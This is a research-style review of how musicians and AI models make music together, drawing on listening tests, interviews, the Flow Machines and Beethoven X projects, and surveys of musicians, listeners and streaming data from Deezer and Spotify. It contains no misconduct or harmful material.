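### Music that a person and a model made together

None of these tests compared co-created music with music made by a person alone and music made by a model alone. Some co-created pieces were probably included unnoticed. The Reddit songs in *Echoes of Humanity* could include some that users built from their own audio uploads, but the study doesn't report results for these separately. Schreiber and colleagues point out a similar problem in an earlier study by Tigre Moura and Maw, whose "AI" symphonic piece was a promotional track that a human arranger had heavily edited. Listeners in that study didn't rate the AI music lower, but they were partly judging the arranger's work.

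The Carnegie Mellon experiment compared melodies that people wrote with and without Udio, but it included none by a model alone. The Hanover design would be easy to extend to cover human, assisted and model-only melodies. One group of students could continue the tune themselves, a second could edit a model's continuation, and a third could only choose the best of ten model continuations. Listeners would then rate all of these alongside the model's unselected output. Comparing the edited melodies with the chosen ones would show how much a person adds by rewriting, beyond choosing well.

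Wu and Holmes tested the label effect with only two labels, "Human" and "AI", so they call for research on how listeners respond when a composer uses AI as a tool or a creative partner. The recording industry's new scheme has an "AI-Assisted" label, and a songwriter who sings her own song over a few bars generated by a model may have to decide whether to use it. Listeners might treat that label much like "Human" or much like "AI".

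## Interviews, workshops and finished works

Whether the songwriter should call her song "AI-Assisted" depends on how she made it, and a listening test can't settle that because listeners hear only the result. Researchers have studied how people make music by interviewing them, reading their journals and following them for weeks, and some musicians have published accounts of their own work. This evidence can show that a way of working is possible and how it felt, but not how common it is or what the same person would have written alone.

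### Four weeks at home, ten weeks in class

Krol, Llano and McCormack (2025), in *Supporting Creative Ownership through Deep Learning-Based Music Variation*, studied Rhapsody Refiner, a tool that can only vary a phrase that the musician has already written and uploaded as a MIDI file. The musician sets what may change, such as the pitches of a melody or the loudness of the notes. The software then hides some of the music at random, and a model fills the gaps.

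Eight practising musicians, ranging from a hobbyist pianist to a composer who also teaches, used the tool for four weeks where they normally work. Each had to compose a song with it. They kept journals, the software recorded how they used it, and the researchers interviewed them at the end.

*Exploring the Collaborative Co-Creation Process with AI* followed 20 students with little or no experience of producing music through a ten-week university course in 2024. They worked in teams of four to six and could use any tool they liked, including Suno. Each team released three songs. The researchers read the teams' weekly records and interviewed nine of the students for about an hour each after the course.

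In other studies, researchers asked musicians about their habits without giving them a particular tool. Newman and colleagues interviewed each of their six creators for 60 to 90 minutes. Tron Gianet, Di Caro and Rapp (2024), in *Human-AI Collaboration Insights from Music Composition*, objected that researchers were mostly studying reactions to existing tools and rarely watched composers at work. They proposed 18 interviews and at least 60 hours of observation, but their paper is a plan without results.

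Caluori and Taylor (2026) interviewed three music practitioners and educators for *AI as a Creative Collaborator in Music*. *An investigation of AI integration in sound designer workflows and experiences* (2026) drew on interviews with nine sound designers, seven music producers and four audio researchers; 17 of the interviewees were men.

All these samples are small, and some participants had reasons to respond favorably. Krol and colleagues recruited people through their laboratory's contacts, and they had designed Rhapsody Refiner with the help of musicians. One researcher in the student study had been the course's teaching assistant. But many of the same experiences recur across the studies, despite very different participants and tools.

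### Help with getting started

Rhapsody Refiner's users seldom wanted a whole variation. They valued what they called moments, a few notes in an otherwise messy result that suggested something they wouldn't have thought of. The composer who teaches described some of these as "stunningly beautiful ideas". With some settings, the output was too random to give a drummer many ideas. The drummer was also less open to suggestions for a song that was already written, and planned to use the tool at the start of the process in future. A jazz guitarist found that the tool never fixed a problem and only added material.

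The creators in Newman and colleagues' study were also most comfortable using AI for early ideas. One turned to models they had trained themselves whenever they got stuck.

AI contributed much more to the students' songs. One student estimated that the AI's first output could shape 70 or 80% of the finished song, and another doubted they would have made a song without it. The psychologist Teresa Amabile divides creative work into setting a task, preparing, generating ideas, judging them and reaching an outcome. The students went almost straight from setting the task to generating ideas, and picked up musical vocabulary by trial and error.

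Participants had trouble judging the models' output. One group ran Suno about 50 times to find a melody. One student settled on the fifth version of a beat because it felt right, and ignored the rest.

The researchers conclude that AI shortened the preparation stage, but a ten-week deadline would also have encouraged students to skip it. No team worked without AI, so the effects of AI and the deadline can't be separated. Caluori and Taylor describe a workflow that begins with analysis, and they argue that people need musical training before they can direct AI well. They base this on only three interviews, so it is closer to professional advice than to a finding.

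The studies offer conflicting evidence on whether AI widens the range of a musician's ideas. Several of Krol and colleagues' musicians said the tool took their music in directions they wouldn't have chosen, while one of the students warned that AI could make people abandon ideas worth developing. The difference may come from the tools, since a fragment leaves more to invent than a finished song does. It may also come from the participants' skill. Neither study measured how varied anyone's ideas were.

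### Trouble with control

The students struggled most after the models had produced their material. One tool supplied a melody, another the chords and a third a voice, and these often didn't fit together. Most tools produced finished audio, which was hard to edit. One student spent four or five hours editing chords by hand, partly because the AI's music was in a different key from the singing. The researchers treat this assembly and repair as a new stage, missing from Amabile's scheme. Newer software, such as Suno's Studio with its separate stems, should make some of this work easier than it was in 2024.

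The creators Newman and colleagues studied were experienced composers, but they also complained that AI tools gave them too little control. They were happy to hand over chores such as naming files or searching for electronic instruments, but objected when a tool made choices that carried their intentions. One, who makes live electronic music, didn't want AI to write the computer code for a piece because the coding and the composing shaped each other. Another composer might treat the same code as a chore, so no list of tasks will separate assistance from replacement for everyone.

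Musicians have similar complaints about text prompts. *MusGU+* (2026), which reviews research on musicians' needs, reports that they struggle to specify timing, arrangement and expressive detail in words. It also finds that they often use generative models as parts of a larger process, which can require technical skill or help from others.

Better output wouldn't necessarily satisfy musicians. When Krol and colleagues asked a drummer whether they would like ready-to-use variations, the drummer said no, because the song would feel less like their own. An electronic producer liked finishing an idea that the software had only half developed. Krol and colleagues suggest that such rough output, which most developers would regard as a fault, keeps experienced musicians active, although they accept that a beginner may not be able to turn a good moment into a song.

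### Whose song is it?

The musicians in Krol and colleagues' study generally felt in control of the process, but they differed on how much of the result they owned. The hobbyist pianist claimed the whole piece, because every variation came from a phrase the pianist had composed. The electronic producer attributed 10% of the song to the software. The drummer felt that the song wouldn't exist without both the musician and the software, but claimed most of it because of the work involved.

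Some students feared losing their sense of ownership. One team chose several weaker tools over a single powerful one because the latter might come close to writing a song by itself. But many students treated the finished songs as their own achievement even when AI had played a decisive part, and the researchers suspect that some of this confidence was misplaced.

Even a small change can weaken a maker's sense of ownership when it affects something they care about. *MultiVerse* (2026), the study of the tool that adapts lyrics to each listener, quotes a songwriter for whom a single changed word felt slightly wrong. Another felt the song was quickly ceasing to be theirs once it contained words they didn't know. But an AI engineer who already used AI in creative work claimed full ownership and regarded the software as a tool. Other participants thought they shared ownership with the listener,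 the algorithm or the company that built it.

Effort may explain much of why musicians feel they wrote the music they make with AI. Pachet, Roy and Carré (2020), in *Assisted music creation with Flow Machines*, compare this feeling to the IKEA effect, people's tendency to overvalue things they have partly made. In their example, cake mixes sold better when the cook had to add an egg, a step that made the cook feel responsible for the cake but changed little about the recipe. If music works the same way, feeling like the author is weak evidence of having shaped the music, and developers could increase the feeling by adding steps that hardly affect the music.

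The drummer also described Rhapsody Refiner as a replacement for having another person suggest ideas, so the tool may have taken a bandmate's place even as it assisted the drummer. One student felt that generating whole songs with Suno left the team less time together and with real instruments. Interviews with a tool's users can easily miss this kind of replacement because they leave out the people who would otherwise have taken part.

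### A survey of 337 works

Finished works offer another way to study how musicians use AI. Pons, Zukowski and colleagues (2025), in *Music and Artificial Intelligence*, collected 337 works made with deep learning, the family of methods behind today's generative models. The researchers work at Stability AI, which makes Stable Audio. They found the works through festivals, artists' websites, social networks and the AI Song Contest, an annual songwriting competition, and recorded how each one used AI:

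- **AI composition:** the artist intervenes very little, as in *Relentless Doppelganger*, a continuous livestream of generated death metal.
- **Co-composition:** a model writes part of the music, such as a bass line or drum pattern.
- **Sound design:** a model produces loops, samples, synthetic voices or audio effects.
- **Lyrics:** a model writes words for the song.
- **Translation:** a model translates the lyrics, and sometimes also sings them. Midnatt's *Masquerade*, for example, exists in six languages.

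One work can belong to several categories. Co-composition and sound design were the most common uses, and lyric writing was also common, particularly in singles. Few works were AI compositions, and only two singles used translation. Pons and colleagues show the other totals by use in charts but list the number of works in each format.

| Format | Works |
|---|---|
| Singles | 212 |
| Live performances | 51 |
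| Albums | 41 |
| Installations | 27 |
| AI voices and generative albums | 4 |
| Operas | 2 |
| Soundtracks | 1 |
| Ballets | 1 |

These numbers add up to 339, so two works may appear under more than one format.

The shortage of AI compositions in the survey partly reflects how the researchers chose the works, so it is weaker evidence than it looks that musicians prefer assistance to replacement. The survey included only people who call themselves artists and take part in artistic debate, and left out people who generate songs for fun. Many of the singles came from the AI Song Contest, whose organisers advised entrants in 2024 not to use Suno or Udio because of pending lawsuits. Deezer now receives roughly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, and the way most AI music is made may be very different from how the committed artists in the survey work.

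Musicians can use even a fully generated song as material for their own work. King Willonius used Udio to create *BBL Drizzy*, and the producer Metro Boomin turned it into a track for other rappers to use. The rapper Drake, whom the song mocked, then rapped over it on *U My Everything*. King Willonius is listed among that song's writers. A count of AI compositions would include *BBL Drizzy* but miss most of this later use.

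### Programs that followed a composer's rules

Pons and colleagues excluded music made without deep learning, which leaves out the best-known early examples, such as the *Illiac Suite* (1957) by Lejaren Hiller and Leonard Isaacson. It was one of the first pieces composed with a computer. Its four movements explore melody; four-voice harmony; rhythm and dynamics; and models based on probability.

As Pachet and colleagues explain, Hiller and Isaacson used a method called generate-and-test, in which the program produces candidate notes at random and rejects any that break the composers' rules. For example, the only rule might be that an eight-note melody must stay in C major. A program that draws whole melodies from all twelve pitches and checks each one at the end needs to draw about 75 melodies on average, while one that checks each note as it goes needs to draw only about 14 notes.

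Hiller and Isaacson wrote the rules the computer used to discard material in the *Illiac Suite*. Pachet and colleagues still find the piece interesting to hear, but they think the method was too limited for professional use because its simple probability model used only the previous step and couldn't imitate a style convincingly.

David Cope, of the University of California, Santa Cruz, began developing his style-copying program, Experiments in Musical Intelligence, in the 1980s. Hutson's *Artificial Intelligence and Musical Creativity*, a 2003 thesis on whether computers can be creative, focuses on this work. Cope supplied the scores and chose which results audiences heard.

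In a listening test, people often failed to tell the Mozart-style pieces by Cope's program from real Mozart. Cope rejected some of the program's pieces, so listeners may have been judging his ear as well as the program, as with the Suno songs posted on Reddit. The results would be much more informative alongside the pieces he rejected.

The Goethe-Institut's *AI music's appearance of originality* argues that even Emily Howell, Cope's later program, depends on the human programmer who teaches it through analysis. This is a fair reply to anyone who calls the program an independent composer, but a weaker objection to co-creation, in which people are supposed to make some of the decisions.

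### Flow Machines

The Flow Machines project ran from 2012 to 2017 at Sony's computer science laboratory in Paris and Sorbonne University. Its main tool for songwriters, Flow Composer, completed partial melodies or chord progressions by imitating songs the user had selected. Pachet led the project, and Carré used the software to make records under the name SKYGGE. Their paper therefore describes their own work, and it is unusually specific about who did what.

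| Song | What the software produced | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| *Daddy's Car* | Melody and chords, after training on 45 Beatles songs | Carré wrote the lyrics and most of the arrangement |
| *In the House of Poetry* | Melodies, chords, some instruments and a synthetic voice | Carré altered a two-bar pattern and played other instruments; Kyrie Kristmanson wrote the lyrics and sang the first part |
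| *Hello Shadow* | Melodies and audio fragments based on material from the singer Stromae | Stromae chose his favourites and improvised part of the vocal; the singer Kiesza wrote the lyrics |
| *Mafia Love* | Nearly all of the melody, and a synthetic voice | Carré made small edits to the melody |
| *Cold Song* | The whole production | Carré chose to cover a song by the composer Henry Purcell |

All of these except *Daddy's Car* are on the album *Hello World*, so a single album covers much of the range from assistance to replacement.

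Pachet and colleagues couldn't successfully automate choosing the songs that the software would learn from or choosing among its results. They also found that more advanced models didn't produce more interesting music. Their deep learning systems wrote Bach-style chorales that were either correct or wrong, with little in between. But the musicians sometimes found a use for errors. The remixer of a track by the French DJ Busy P kept an odd slowdown that the software had caused by accident.

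Pachet and colleagues argue that the approach worked, citing favourable reviews, 12 million streams by April 2020, and the established musicians who put their names to the songs. The musicians' decision to do so is fairly persuasive evidence of how they felt. The streams are harder to interpret, because two of the 15 songs account for nearly three quarters of them and publicity about AI probably attracted some listeners. Pachet and colleagues also acknowledge that *Daddy's Car* is a pastiche. It reuses a descending bass pattern from the Beatles' *Michelle* and was not meant to be novel.

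Pachet was more cautious in an interview for ESMH's *European AI music* (2025). He argued that cheap production tools have led to many more mediocre tracks and a few more excellent ones. In his view, good tools help people with a discerning ear and otherwise make music more alike. His opinion is informed by years of building such tools, but the Flow Machines songs can't confirm it, because the project worked mainly with accomplished musicians and never compared their songs with what they would have written without the software.

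### Completing Beethoven's Tenth

Beethoven died in 1827, leaving several dozen sketches for a tenth symphony. In 1988 the musicologist Barry Cooper assembled 250 bars from the sketches into a version of the first movement, according to AIhub's *How a team of musicologists and computer scientists completed Beethoven's unfinished 10th* (2021). Deutsche Telekom later commissioned a team to complete other parts of the symphony with AI. The Beethoven Orchestra performed the result in Bonn in October 2021.

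People made important choices before any model wrote a note. In *Beethoven X*, the research team's account, Gotham, Song and colleagues (2022) explain that one sketch has missing or ambiguous note heads. At one point the handwriting alone favoured an E flat, but they chose a D because it fitted a pattern in Beethoven's other late works. They also used an old hymn that Beethoven had only named in his notes.

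The team then built separate models to continue melodies, add harmony, write transitions and assign notes to instruments. They trained these on music by Beethoven or music he could have known. The model for continuing melodies became inconsistent in longer passages, so the composer Walter Werzowa assembled the symphony in pieces. According to Scientific American, he picked the best of the e-mailed results early each morning.

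Gotham and colleagues' guiding principle was to use only generated material in the final work. But Werzowa could use as little as one bar at a time, recombine bars freely and ask for new versions as often as he liked. If he had 20 versions of each bar in an eight-bar passage, he could build 25.6 billion different passages without writing a note himself. A person can therefore still shape much of a score that consists entirely of generated material.

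This freedom also weakens one of the team's arguments for using AI. Gotham and colleagues hoped that a model trained only on suitable music would avoid a modern composer's personal style and knowledge of later music. But Werzowa knew later music when he judged the options, and his own taste could still influence the result through his choices.

Some critics were scathing. Lebrecht (2022), in *The thin, grim line between music and necrophilia*, called the opening "a student-essay paraphrase of the fifth symphony". Jan Swafford, a composer and Beethoven biographer, admits in his review for the magazine VAN that he knew roughly what he would think when the editors commissioned it. He may have been right about the music, but his admission shows why a review of a work labelled as AI can't separate the music from the label.

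Anthony Brandt (2023) criticized the completion in more detail by comparing it with Beethoven's Ninth. He found that the model captured some features of spontaneous creativity, such as speed and a large supply of ideas, but thought it was less equipped for deliberate creativity, which includes revising and developing unusual choices. This fits the trouble with longer passages. Few symphonies would do well in a comparison with the Ninth, however, and the weaknesses could also come from Werzowa's selection or the thin sketches.

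In a fairer test, another composer would complete the same movements from the same sketches without AI. Cooper's version doesn't allow this comparison because he concentrated on the first movement, while the AI team completed the third and fourth.

### Two recent accounts

*Musical Mirrors* (2026) documents 16 pieces written between July 2025 and March 2026, including songs in English and French and three piano solos. The author wrote all the words, melodies and harmonies, partly because the songs were a way to work through personal emotions. A language model commented on drafts, suggested ways to describe the music's effect and sometimes disagreed.

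Under this report's definitions, a piece can count as co-created if a model's comments changed the composer's decisions, even if the model contributed no notes. Listening tests and detectors could not detect that influence, and a survey of finished works would probably miss such pieces unless their composers disclosed it.

*I made this (sort of)* (2025), a first-person account of working with Suno and Udio, argues that writing a prompt gives someone only a weak claim to authorship, however many attempts it took. The claim is stronger when a person performs or rearranges the output. In the paper's example, *Funk and Data in Deutschland*, a group of music engineers arranged a song generated with both services and played it live. This view is stricter than the one held by many of the students, who felt proud of songs in which AI had done most of the work.

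First-person accounts record doubts and discarded ideas that a short interview would miss, but the same person makes the music, selects the evidence and interprets it. *Musical Mirrors* could have addressed part of this problem by using a coin toss before each piece to decide whether to consult the model, then having outside listeners rate all the pieces without knowing which were which. With eight pieces in each group, the average ratings would have to differ by about 1.5 standard deviations to give the test an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a modest effect would require many more pieces, and therefore years of songwriting.

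## Surveys of musicians and listeners

Published estimates of how many musicians use AI range from about a third to nearly nine in ten. The lowest come from societies that collect royalties for songwriters and composers, and the highest from companies that sell AI tools to musicians. Much of the gap arises because these organisations surveyed different groups and defined use differently.

Four of the main surveys cover royalty societies. Goldmedia's *AI and Music* (2024) covers members of APRA AMCOS in Australia and New Zealand, and an earlier Goldmedia report covers members of GEMA in Germany and SACEM in France. SGAE's *Estudio sobre el impacto económico y social de la IA* (2025) covers Spain, and Teosto's *AI in the music industry 2025* (2025) covers Finland. Two more come from companies. LANDR, which sells automatic mastering, surveyed its own community for *How Musicians Really Use AI*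 (2025). Water & Music's *Tools, Not Tricks* (2026) describes a survey for Moises, whose app splits recordings into stems.

| Who answered | When | Respondents | Had used AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of GEMA and SACEM | Late 2023 | 14,795 | 35% |
| Members of APRA AMCOS | May–June 2024 | 4,274 | 38% |
| Members of SGAE | December 2024–January 2025 | 1,257 | 34% |
| Teosto members and others in Finnish music | December 2024–January 2025 | 1,108 | 47% |
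| LANDR's community | September–October 2025 | 1,241 | 87% |
| Musicians, about 80% of them from Moises's users and followers | November–December 2025 | 1,525 | 67% |

### Who answered

People who follow a company that sells AI tools are more likely than other musicians to use AI. Even so, a third of the Moises sample said they hadn't used AI for music in the past year or weren't sure whether they had. Some of them may follow the company without using its app. Others may use it to isolate a bass line and not think of that as AI, in which case the survey undercounts AI use.

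The royalty societies' members tend to be older and well established. In the Spanish sample, 79% were 45 or over, compared with 58% in the Finnish one, which may explain part of the difference between 34% and 47%. AI use does not consistently fall with age, though. In Germany and France, 51% of members under 35 had used AI, compared with 25% of those aged 55 or over. In Australia and New Zealand, use was highest among people aged 45 to 54, at 45%, compared with 33% among those under 25.

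People also chose whether to answer. APRA AMCOS's 4,274 respondents were about 3.6% of its more than 119,000 members, and those with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to reply. SGAE reports a margin of error of 2.8 percentage points, which covers random sampling error but not self-selection.

The company surveys are also more recent. Teosto's *A third of music authors are already using AI* (2023) found that about a third of respondents in Finland had used AI in 2023. Just over a year later, the figure was 47%. Two surveys from early 2026 drew on broader groups than the customers of one AI company. Muse Group, which owns the recording program Audacity and the notation program MuseScore, surveyed its users for *Real musicians on AI in music* (2026). According to the blog AI Musicpreneur, 70% of the 1,200 US respondents already used AI. Sound On Sound's *AI & Music Tech In 2026*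 found that about one in five producers used AI regularly and almost half used it occasionally or experimentally. Both results are close to Moises's 67%, so roughly two thirds may be a fair estimate for musicians who work on computers, though it is probably too high for composers in general.

### What counted as use

LANDR asked about 52 ways of using AI, including cover art and analysing audience statistics. A long list makes a high total almost certain. If only 4% of musicians used AI for each of the 52 purposes, and the uses were independent, the share using it for at least one would be:

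1 − 0.96⁵² = 0.88

That is almost exactly LANDR's figure. Real uses aren't independent, because someone who makes cover art with AI is more likely to write promotional posts with it too. Many of the uses must also be much more common than 4%. But the calculation shows why 87% can't be read as the share of musicians who compose with AI.

The Finnish survey shows how much the results depend on how AI use is defined, because the same 1,108 people answered every question. Of these, 47% had used AI for something related to music, 35% in making music, 21% for composing, lyrics or the creative process, and 6% to create a complete song.

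Most surveys also count someone who has tried AI once as a user. Among the APRA AMCOS members who had used AI, 15% had tried it only once and 51% used it rarely. A third used it at least quite often, or about 13% of everyone surveyed. In Finland, 80% of those who used AI in making music said they used it very little or fairly little, so the heavier users were about 7% of the whole sample.

### Chores or composing?

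The surveys' breakdowns by task agree much more closely than their headline figures. The table gives shares of all respondents, so the figures for Spain and Moises, published as shares of AI users, were converted.

| Who answered | Any use | Recording, editing, mixing or mastering | Composing or creative work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEMA and SACEM members | 35% | 15% | 11% |
| APRA AMCOS members | 38% | 17% | 14% |
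| SGAE members | 34% | 18% | 17% |
| Finnish respondents | 47% | 18% | 21% |
| Moises sample | 67% | 22% (mixing and mastering only) | 19% (melody and chord ideas only) |

Respondents in the Moises sample reported nearly twice as much AI use as those in the Spanish one, but about the same amount of AI help with composing. Most of the difference came from stem separation, which 71% of the Moises sample's AI users had tried and which many people install the app to do. The company's finding that musicians mainly want AI for unglamorous tasks therefore partly reflects what it sells. Muse Group's survey supports this finding better, since its respondents most commonly used AI for noise reduction and audio clean-up.

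Outside these groups, musicians use AI for composing as well as for technical work. Technical work is slightly more common than composing in Germany, France, Australia and New Zealand, about equally common in Spain, and less common in Finland. Among APRA AMCOS members who used AI creatively, the most common uses were lyrics (56%) and exploring ideas (54%), and 23% had generated complete songs from prompts. These users made up about 3% of all the members surveyed, compared with 16% of the Moises sample. In LANDR's survey, 29% of respondents used song generators, mostly for parts such as vocals or instruments.

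Users generally think AI contributes little to their compositions. In Germany and France, 84% of those who used AI creatively said it contributed less than a quarter of their work. In Spain, 47% of users said it contributed less than 1%. But SGAE asked all 428 AI users this question, and only about half of them had used AI creatively, so many of the lowest answers may come from people who only master or promote their songs with it. Among the 99 Spanish users who used AI often, 23% said it contributed half or more. These percentages are rough guesses, because a composer has no obvious way to measure how much AI contributed when a chord it suggested changed the rest of the song.

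Using AI for only part of a song can still replace someone. One LANDR respondent, quoted by Hypebot (2025), described using AI like "a band of session musicians". Another generates vocals to avoid asking somebody else to sing. In the Moises survey, 20% of AI users said that AI had cut their costs for studio time or session musicians.

### What musicians hope for and fear

Respondents most often hope that AI will give practical help. In Finland, 70% thought AI could support creative work by automating manual processes, and 50% saw it as a source of inspiration. Among APRA AMCOS members, 54% agreed that AI can support the human creative process, compared with 38% of respondents in Germany and France.

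People who already use AI report some specific gains. In the Moises survey, 40% had learned more songs with its help, 33% had tried new genres or styles, 29% had finished more tracks and 28% had got past a creative block. The figure for new genres or styles is the closest any of these surveys comes to measuring individual range. However, Water & Music asked what AI had helped people achieve, so respondents could not report a loss. SGAE asked Spanish users a more neutral question, and 36% said AI increased their capacity to create and produce, 23% said they saved money, 4% said they earned more and 15% said they saw no effect.

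Fears about AI are mostly about money. In 2025, Teosto asked Finnish respondents about six threats, five of which it had also asked about in 2023. The share who were quite or very concerned rose for all five.

| Threat | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair distribution of income from music | 80% | 88% |
| Unfair competition from AI music made without permission | Not asked | 87% |
| Plagiarism | 74% | 85% |
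| Lower income from music | 70% | 83% |
| Creative work becoming less important | 72% | 81% |
| AI replacing humans in making music | 54% | 64% |

More people worried about pay than about replacement. The share willing to let AI companies use their music in return for compensation rose from 49% in 2023 to 64%. In Australia and New Zealand, 82% feared that AI could leave music creators unable to make a living from their work, and 65% thought the risks outweighed the opportunities, while 9% thought the opposite.

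Finnish musicians are using AI more, but the share with a positive attitude towards it fell from 43% in 2023 to 28% in 2025. Those under 35 said they understood AI best but had the highest share of negative attitudes, at 75%. In the Moises survey, 58% of users worried about authenticity and 55% about copyright, although 92% would still recommend AI tools to other musicians, according to Water & Music.

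The survey results differ most on income. Four out of five Finnish respondents said AI had already reduced theirs. Fewer than 4% of the earning musicians in the Moises survey said the same, while 26% said AI had increased their income. The samples and the answer options both differ. Teosto's chart has only four answers, from a large reduction to a large increase, with no option for "no change". Water & Music included that option, and 56% chose it. Many of the Finnish respondents who saw no effect may have picked a small reduction as the nearest fit. Neither group could observe what it would have earned without AI.

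Both kinds of organisation have a stake in the results. Moises and LANDR want musicians to feel comfortable with AI tools. The royalty societies are campaigning for AI companies to pay for the music they train on, and they publish forecasts of lost income alongside their surveys. According to CISAC's *AI could reduce music authors' rights revenues in Spain*, SGAE's study projects that generative AI could put about 28% of Spanish copyright revenue at risk by 2028 without new regulation.

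### What listeners told Ipsos

For the streaming service Deezer's second annual listener survey, published in November 2026, Ipsos questioned 9,000 people in the United States, Canada, Brazil, the United Kingdom, France, the Netherlands, Germany and Japan. Wendel (2026) reports in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* that 67% believed AI could lead to a loss of creativity in music production, up three points from 2025. The survey also found that 69% thought fully AI-generated music threatened artists' livelihoods, and 80% wanted clear labels on both fully AI-generated and AI-assisted music.

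Listeners distinguish between assistance and replacement, but not very sharply. While 54% would find it unacceptable for a favourite artist to make a full track with little human involvement, only 45% thought it acceptable for that artist to use AI to produce, mix or master tracks, which are among the most common uses in the musicians' surveys. Our songwriter might use the "AI-Assisted" label from the recording industry's new scheme to reassure fans that she sang and played the song herself, but still put off many who would rather she hadn't used AI at all.

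Opinions vary by country and can change quickly. In Brazil, 61% thought AI could be a valuable tool for making music, compared with 35% across all eight countries. In the United States, the share who thought so fell by 17 points in a year, to 37%.

Deezer has a commercial interest in finding strong demand for labels. Since 2025 it has tagged AI music and kept it out of its recommendations, and it advertises this as an advantage over its rivals. Ipsos did the polling, which makes the numbers more credible, but respondents could support labels without giving anything up. Asking whether they would pay extra for a service with labels would have tested how much they want them.

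Deezer also argues that listeners don't know what is in their own playlists. Among streaming users in the survey, 74% thought their playlists had no fully AI-generated music. But nearly 57% of the more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October had at least one such track. If the two groups were alike, at least 31% of listeners would have AI music without realising it (74 + 57 − 100). The groups may differ, though, and the 57% includes anyone with even one AI-generated track in a library of thousands.

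### Why opinions can't settle the creative question

In Spain, SGAE found that 75% of its respondents agreed at least somewhat that AI will make all music more alike, and 73% agreed that it can help composers in the creative process. At least 48% therefore agreed with both. Both views could easily be right, since a tool can widen one composer's range while making music as a whole less diverse. But these are predictions, and a composer can't judge from her own work whether thousands of other people's songs are becoming more similar.

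Musicians may misjudge their own work, as Doshi and Hauser found writers did. Listeners' stated views are also a poor guide to what they will enjoy, because a label can change their response to the same recording. Of the 67% of people who expect a loss of creativity, some may mean duller songs, others more similar songs and others less human effort.

Some musicians also hide their use of AI. In a 2023 survey by the studio company Pirate, a quarter of 1,141 musicians had tried AI and more than half would conceal it, according to Sound On Sound's *Pirate reveal AI in music survey results*. People have less reason to lie in an anonymous questionnaire than in a public credit, but some may still understate their use. Research described in Euronews' *Alarming study reveals that almost 40 per cent of music released globally* (2026) found AI in nearly two fifths of the music released in July 2026.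 The people who submitted those tracks had labelled about a third of them "human-made", according to Kielty's *Nearly 40% of New Music Released Was AI-Generated, a New Study Finds* (2026). Some of these people may have been dishonest, but others may have considered a song they wrote and sang human-made despite a few AI-generated bars.

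## Data from streaming services and music generators

Streaming services can use software to search audio for traces left by AI generators, so they don't have to rely on what musicians admit about AI. Deezer has run such a detector on newly delivered tracks since January 2025 and publishes the totals. But Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026) explains that the system doesn't typically tag AI-assisted tracks. A songwriter who sings her own song over a few generated bars would normally count as a human musician. Deezer's totals are therefore much better evidence about replacement, and about the flooding of streaming services, than about co-creation.

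### Half of the uploads, few of the plays

Fully AI-generated tracks made up about a tenth of the music delivered to Deezer each day in January 2025 and about half by June 2026. Wendel gave a figure for November 2025 on Deezer's behalf, and Music Business Worldwide's *75,000 AI-generated tracks now flood Deezer daily* gives one for January 2026.

| Month | AI tracks a day | Share of deliveries | Other tracks a day (calculated) |
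|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | about 10% | 90,000 |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% | 97,000 |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 94,000 |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | 95,000 |
| June 2026 | 90,000 | over 50% on peak days | about 90,000 |

The last column is the total deliveries implied by the AI share, minus the AI tracks. It is approximate, but it hardly changes while the number of AI tracks grows ninefold. AI music therefore seems to have added to what people were already uploading. But nobody knows how many tracks musicians would have uploaded without generators, and many could have shifted from unassisted to assisted songs without changing this figure.

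Deezer's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026) gives the newest count, from October. It is still nearly 90,000 AI tracks a day, so growth may have levelled off over the summer. Deezer also reports detecting more than 42 million AI tracks between January 2025 and August 2026. It tagged 13.4 million in 2025, which fits that year's daily counts. The remaining 28.6 million would mean about 118,000 a day in 2026, more than Deezer was receiving, so the total may include older tracks that the detector found in the existing catalogue.

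The detector's errors probably have little effect on these totals. Deezer says the detector misses about two AI tracks in every 1,000 and wrongly flags fewer than one human-made track in 10,000. With about 90,000 of each arriving daily, it would miss about 180 AI tracks and wrongly flag fewer than nine human-made ones.

AI tracks account for only 1 to 3% of streams on Deezer, and the company judged up to 85% of those streams to be fraudulent in 2025. Streaming fraud usually means using automated accounts to play tracks and collect the royalties. If AI tracks receive 2% of streams and 85% of those are fraudulent, genuine listening to AI music is about 0.3% of all streams. Deezer found that 8% of streams across its whole catalogue were fraudulent, and on the same assumptions AI tracks would account for about a fifth of them.

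Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, so their low share of streams doesn't show that listeners reject AI music. Wendel found that people who join from other services often bring AI tracks with them. In July 2026 Deezer announced that it would take down AI tracks that were used for fraud or that nobody had streamed for six months. It plans to let users exclude AI music from their searches by the end of the year.

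### AI music on Spotify

Spotify doesn't publicly label AI music or exclude it from recommendations, so its play counts are a better guide to what listeners do when AI tracks compete with others. In *An Empirical Analysis of AI Slop in Music Streaming* (2026), Wu, Passananti and colleagues at the University of Chicago studied these counts without downloading any music. They started with a list, released by the activist group Anna's Archive, of 256 million Spotify tracks. Removing duplicates left 185 million, about 53 million of them released since the start of 2024, around the time Suno and Udio arrived.

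The researchers then looked up each recent track on Deezer and copied Deezer's label. They found 40.7 million of the tracks, or 77%. Most of the missing tracks came from countries where Deezer isn't available, such as India and Russia, so the results mainly describe music released in the West.

In January 2024, less than 1% of each week's new tracks were AI-generated. In the week of 3 November 2025, the researchers counted 202,046 AI tracks, 238,646 human-made ones and 60,022 they couldn't classify, which puts the AI share at 40% or more. The November figure is less certain than the earlier ones, because Anna's Archive claimed nearly complete coverage only up to July 2025.

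The count also leaves out tracks that Spotify had already removed. Wu and colleagues report 75 million such tracks and describe them as AI-generated. The law firm Venable (2026) gives the same total for an unnamed streaming service but calls them spam tracks, which can include human recordings uploaded many times. It is therefore unclear how many of the removed tracks were AI-generated.

In the finding that 93% of AI music gets few if any plays, "few if any" means fewer than 1,000, the point below which Spotify pays no royalties and publishes no exact count. Most human-made tracks don't reach 1,000 plays either.

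| Plays, January to May 2026 | AI-generated tracks | Human-made tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1,000 | 92.7% | 67.5% |
| At least 100,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| At least 10 million | 0.0002% | 0.02% |

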